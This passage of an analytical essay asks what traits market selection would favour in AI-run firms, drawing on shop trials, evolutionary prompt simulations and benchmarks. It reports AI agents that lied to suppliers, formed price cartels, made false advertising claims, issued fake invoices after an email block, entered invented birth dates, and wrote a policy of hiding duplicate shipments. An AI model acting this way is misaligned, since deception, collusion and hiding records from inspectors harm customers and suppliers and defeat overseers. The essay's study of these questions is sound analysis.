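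Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, agreed that software could control a legal entity but saw this as a danger. According to Arbel and colleagues, he argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he thought they would mainly be useful for crime, and he feared they would move to the places with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues would instead eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps, because an agent that wants to avoid responsibility will not register voluntarily.

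Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize decentralized autonomous organizations, which software can govern through rules their members accept. Arbel and colleagues cite these laws as a precedent but want to avoid the anonymity such organizations are known for. Ownership also matters for selection, because a firm with a known owner has someone who can add money, replace the manager or close it. A memberless LLC would have only its own earnings and whatever it could borrow, so its survival would depend more directly on market competition than that of almost any firm run by people.

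### Shops that can afford to lose money

Real trials have so far involved small businesses whose owners were willing to tolerate losses. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

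For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, changed how the shop worked, and gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve its plans. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, and The Decoder reported that the shop was making money. The improvement came entirely from changes within one shop, rather than from a better shop driving it out.

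A vending machine business that a similar agent ran for the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters persuaded the agent to give away all its stock, but Andon Labs went on to open larger ones.

In April 2026 the founders of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, gave the shop and $100,000 to Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September Luna had $60,000 left, and Slashdot relayed a reporter's account that the shop was empty and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. If the shop kept losing money at the average rate of those five months, the remaining money would run out around the spring of 2027.

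The Stockholm café began with about $21,000. Within a month it had spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup, and taken only $5,700 in sales. It was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI's running costs equalled or exceeded the day's revenue. An ordinary café with these results would probably have closed by then.

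Andon Labs decides whether these businesses close. Its founders signed the San Francisco lease, and the company formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Andon Labs runs the shops to learn how AI managers behave, so even a shop that loses money can be worth keeping open. The shops' survival is therefore weak evidence of whether customers would support them.

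The losses are also weak evidence about later AI-run firms, because models are improving quickly. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that he didn't think people could do much better than AI at running the vending machine in Anthropic's office. He said AI did best in simple businesses, while cafés and shops were harder because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. Vending may therefore be among the first trades in which AI-run firms have to cover their costs from their own earnings.

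A real test of market selection would need many AI-run firms with different owners willing to let them fail, and enough variety among the AI managers for the failures to matter. Pion could supply enough firms, but they would all use the same platform. If the Stockholm café closed, its instructions and records might disappear with it, but other firms would go on using Gemini.

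## What traits would selection favour in AI-run firms?

No real market has yet had enough AI-run firms to show which kinds last. The closest substitute is the simulation in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), where AI agents earn money and altered copies of the successful ones replace those that go bankrupt.

### A market in arithmetic

Each simulation run had 20 agents and 25 rounds. The agents all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each round they got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it. They then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had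 Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" to make a new agent.

In one market, each wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, whatever its length. In the other, agents paid 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) they produced, whether the answer was right or wrong. To break even, an agent had to get 80 per cent of its answers right in the first market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, the average agent got 37 per cent right and used about 310 tokens per answer, so it lost more than 200 units a round in either market and could expect to go bankrupt in about the fifth round.

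Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
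| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral condition tests whether Claude's rewriting changes the prompts in a consistent direction even without selection. Accuracy rose by 29 points there. With only ten runs this could be chance (adjusted p = 0.12), but it is half the 57-point rise in the market that fined errors, so rewriting may account for a good part of that rise. The market that charged for tokens gives stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition despite any tendency of the rewriting to raise it.

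Accuracy collapsed in that market although errors had no price, because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, meaning traits that tend to vary together. The model does long multiplication much better when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was about as strong within each condition. The Price equation shows what follows. Suppose an agent's success $w$ falls by $b$ for each extra token $x$ and does not otherwise depend on its accuracy $y$. The selection term for accuracy is then

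$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, y)}{\bar{w}} = -\frac{b\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\bar{w}}$$

which is negative whenever agents that use more tokens are also more accurate. Selection for cheap answers therefore lowers accuracy too, until someone finds a cheap way to be accurate.

By the end, prompts in the market that charged for tokens included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". No agent was cutting corners on purpose. The experimenters never told the agents, or the model that rewrote their prompts, about the payment rule, and they gave the agents no feedback or memory. Alchian's argument about the hand and machine bakeries applies here, with copying added.

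The change was fast. That market replaced only about 50 agents per run, two and a half times its population, but in eight of ten runs every agent at the end descended from a single founder. It was also unfinished, since the average agent still used 160 tokens and lost 60 a round.

However, Pilgrim and colleagues selected agents rather than firms. Their agents had no staff, owners, suppliers or lasting customers, and did not trade with one another. The experimenters did the copying, much as wind or tide dispersed the cells in the patch model. The result applies most directly to firms that rent the same model and copy one another's instructions. It comes from one model and one kind of task. Nobody has yet tested a market that prices both accuracy and tokens.

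### Competition without bankruptcy

Several other experiments put AI systems in competition, but changed them by training or by rewriting their instructions, not by replacing the ones that failed. These experiments show what AI systems can learn from competition, but not whether firms that learn such things would outlast the others.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, played by another model, chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained each model on the messages that won. In some runs they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons for choosing.

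The trained models usually won more often, and harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent for Qwen but fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent for Llama. The increases look larger when expressed as percentages of a low starting rate, and the abstract sometimes combines figures from different training methods. For example, it reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced that gain increased deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent. The gain in persuasion also held with people, who preferred a trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

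In the clearest example, a watch case's product description did not mention its material, but after training the model advertised it as silicone. A seller who rewards whatever sells can therefore get false claims without asking for them, though the experiment had no refunds, bad reviews or lawsuits to discourage such claims.

In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), six models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. A client model chose the winner, and an auditor model that knew each bidder's real abilities counted false claims. After one session, each bidder reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns that contained a deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

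The experiment by Ying and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, rare alternatives cannot spread. The agents revised their instructions only once, and between 84 and 94 per cent of sessions already contained a falsehood before they did. The experiment also lacked a clean test of honesty. After Gemini revised its instructions with honesty as the guide, it won every contract but still made more than five false claims a session, by the auditor's count. The client also had no way to remember who had lied, and such memory is usually what makes a reputation valuable.

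*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of GPT-5.2 sold rival products for 30 periods, after which another AI studied the records and rewrote the prompt that both sellers shared. The sellers could see each other's prices but could not communicate. Prices were above the competitive level before any rewriting. Three rounds of rewriting did not significantly change total profit, but pricing became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would have been if one owner had set both prices. The later prompts included advice to keep a stable discount relative to the rival and avoid ties.

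The shared prompt matters here because the optimizer's objective was the two sellers' combined profit, much as if two shops rented their manager from the same vendor. Selection between the sellers could undo this arrangement. In the earlier example of a town with two firms, each earned 1,012.5 when both restricted output to 22.5 units. If one raises its output to 30, it earns 1,125 and the other earns 844, so if firms copied whichever local firm earned more, selection would favour breaking the agreement. Shared software may therefore be more likely to lead to high prices than competition among independently designed firms.

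Vending-Bench, a simulation run by Andon Labs, is closer to running a whole firm. A model gets $500 and a vending machine, deals with suppliers and customers for a simulated year, and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. No competitor changes its underlying model or leaves descendants, so Arena compares fixed competitors.

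Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, but did not always profit from them. In a July 2026 game described by TechFeed, it finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three newer models did not collude in four Arena games, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But all three lied to suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its old one had charged these lower prices.

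Models that lie do not reliably score higher. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, made the most money when playing alone, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, which lied, made $14,428 but cost $104 to run, against $810 for Astra. After these fees, Astra was ahead by $381, which is less than the uncertainty in its average score. An owner who looked only at profit would have little reason to prefer either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a contrary case, in which a model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less.

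### Domesticated or feral?

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made a general case for pessimism in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, developers copy them with changes, and some spread more than others, so they can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to favour systems that replace people, deceive others and gain power. He calls such systems selfish because of how they behave, regardless of what, if anything, they want.

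The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They agree that AI development can meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but think it resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild, because people choose which systems to keep and copy, and can look ahead and select for obedience. Vendors can compete ruthlessly to supply docile machines, just as breeders compete to supply docile dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems which "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

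*Evolvable AI* (2026), by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, distinguishes breeder conditions, in which people control which systems reproduce, from ecosystem conditions, in which systems spread or disappear according to how they fare in their surroundings. In *Domesticated, Not Feral*, Boudry replies that evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat. Müller and colleagues respond that the threat is "too grave to be left to intuition". Much of the disagreement seems to be about how close ecosystem conditions are and how much evidence to wait for.

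A product market has features of both. An owner who picks an AI manager and reads its instructions is acting as a breeder, but the owner also has to stay in business. Suppose two firms of equal size reinvest everything they earn. One has a careful AI manager and earns 7 per cent a year on its capital, while the other has a careless one and earns 10. After about 25 years, the careful firm is half its rival's size. If new competitors then push both returns down by 8 percentage points, the careful firm loses 1 per cent a year while the careless one still earns 2. Owners can therefore breed for traits that reduce profit, but only within the margin that competition leaves them. The evidence that profitable firms hardly outgrow their rivals suggests that this margin is often wide, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view for now.

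The argument is weaker when the breeder cannot see the trait. Suppose 20 of 100 AI managers cheat their customers, and an audit catches half of the cheats. Removing those leaves 10 cheats among 90 managers. If the audit always misses the same kind of cheating, repeating it won't catch the remaining 10, and copying the managers that passed will copy those cheats too.

Complete control over breeding doesn't prevent side effects either. Muir chose every parent, but his hens became violent because he selected for individual egg production. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled which agents left copies, and their rule still produced calculators that were usually wrong. Their experiment also offers some hope for domestication, because the heritable material was plain English. A breeder who read the prompts could have guessed that an instruction to show no working was reducing accuracy.

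Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject the emphasis on selfishness altogether in *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (2026). The arithmetic market supports at least the claim that harm does not require selfishness. Its surviving agents took payment for useless answers, as a selfish agent might, but they did not know they were being paid.

A product market would move towards ecosystem conditions if AI-run firms could pay for their own copies, rewrite their own instructions and continue without an owner. A memberless LLC would remove the owner, and automatic prompt optimization already reduces the need for a person to rewrite the instructions. Most current trials are closer to breeding because someone still decides what to fund.

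### The candidates

Low cost is the best-supported trait that selection would favour. Experiments have shown this directly, with token use roughly halving in the market that charged for tokens, and the ordinary theory of competition also predicts it. But selection favours cheap computing only if firms pay for their own. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models started 15 real businesses in November 2026 with $1,000 each. After 77 hours every business had lost money, a total of $2,742, but Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that this figure leaves out the cost of computing. A backer who chose between businesses using losses calculated this way would not be selecting for cheap computing.

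The prediction that selection would favour internal coherence is theoretical, with indirect experimental support. In Petersson (2025), *Vending-Bench*, even models that usually made a profit had runs in which they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so more memory alone might not have prevented them. Firms that keep making such mistakes should run out of money sooner, as the argument about A-corps also assumes. But nobody has yet let incoherent firms fail and measured the traits of the survivors. Vendors are also improving coherence for all their customers at once, which leaves less difference between firms for the market to select on.

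The case for retained earnings is also theoretical, and AI could strengthen or weaken it. The formal results on survival showed that firms with large reserves are more likely to survive bad luck, but competition can take away the surplus they would save. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents bid for the right to handle tasks and new agents replace bankrupt ones. If the same kind of task keeps returning and its payoffs are stable, agents that bid more than they can expect to earn eventually go broke, while the highest surviving bid moves towards the value of the best available specialist. An agent that expects to earn 10 from a task can save 4 each time it wins with a bid of 6, but only 1 if rivals force it to bid 9.

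Easy copying could also make reserves less important. If the owner of a failed AI-run shop can restart it elsewhere with the same model, instructions and records, its routines survive even though the company does not. Short tests can also reward businesses for hoarding money, whether or not they could become profitable. The smallest loss in *Make Me a Million-Bench* was $18, at a business called Exhibit Volume that had sold nothing. A backer who judged the businesses by their losses after 77 hours would have kept it, but would have learned very little about whether it could make a profit.

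Selection can also favour neglecting quality that nobody measures. This happened among agents in the arithmetic market, but it remains a prediction for firms. For example, if clients of AI-run bookkeeping firms notice the fee but not the mistakes, selection could favour firms that lower their fees by checking their work less.

| Firm | Cost per account | Mistakes caught | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
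| Quick | 10 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Middling | 20 | 70% | 1.0 |
| Thorough | 30 | 90% | 0.8 |

After a year, the average share of mistakes caught, weighted by firm size, falls from 70 to 67.3 per cent, although no firm has become less careful. The fall depends on thoroughness being expensive. If a new model made the thorough firm the cheapest, selection for low cost would raise quality even if clients never checked it. Predicting what selection will favour therefore requires knowing what each trait costs. Measuring quality also helps, as the market with fines for errors showed, but only if the measurement captures what customers need.

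The experiments show mainly that AI managers differ in lawfulness. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it switched to billing strangers through a payment service. The agents' fake invoices totalled $12,431, and the researchers immediately voided them. Qwen 3.8's switch from one kind of misconduct to another is adaptation within a single business and provides no evidence about selection.

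In theory, competition favours lawful AI-run firms only where breaking the law costs more than it earns. The tax-evading bakery saved 0.10 a loaf but had a one in five chance of a 0.60 fine, so its expected fine of 0.12 exceeded the saving. The chance of being caught could be different for AI-run firms. In its own notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and an inspector who can read such notes might catch half of all offenders, raising the expected fine to 0.30. If firms learned to leave no such traces and detection fell to one in ten, the expected fine would be 0.06, less than the saving, and evasion would be profitable.

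The last candidate, less human oversight, is still a conjecture. Suppose a person who reviews an AI manager's decisions costs the firm 5,000 a month and prevents 4,000 a month in losses to it. A firm without the reviewer makes 1,000 more a month, and strong competition could eliminate firms that keep one. If the reviewer also prevents 10,000 a month in damage to the public, removing the reviewer is bad for society but still profitable, unless courts make the firm pay for the damage or an insurer charges at least 1,000 a month more for cover without a reviewer.

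The only real trial that bears on whether AI-run firms do better without human help gives weak evidence that they don't. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Gemini 4 Neon handled tasks that the other models sent to a human, and it lost the most, $256 per business on average. GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times and lost the least, $89, but mainly because it spent little, and it made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 lost $203 per business but made 11 of the 12 sales. Neon's independence included entering invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. With five businesses per model and just over three days of trading, the trial can't separate the effect of human help from that of advertising spending. If AI managers keep improving, a human reviewer will have fewer costly mistakes to prevent, so firms could save more by removing the reviewer just as the remaining mistakes become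 harder to notice.
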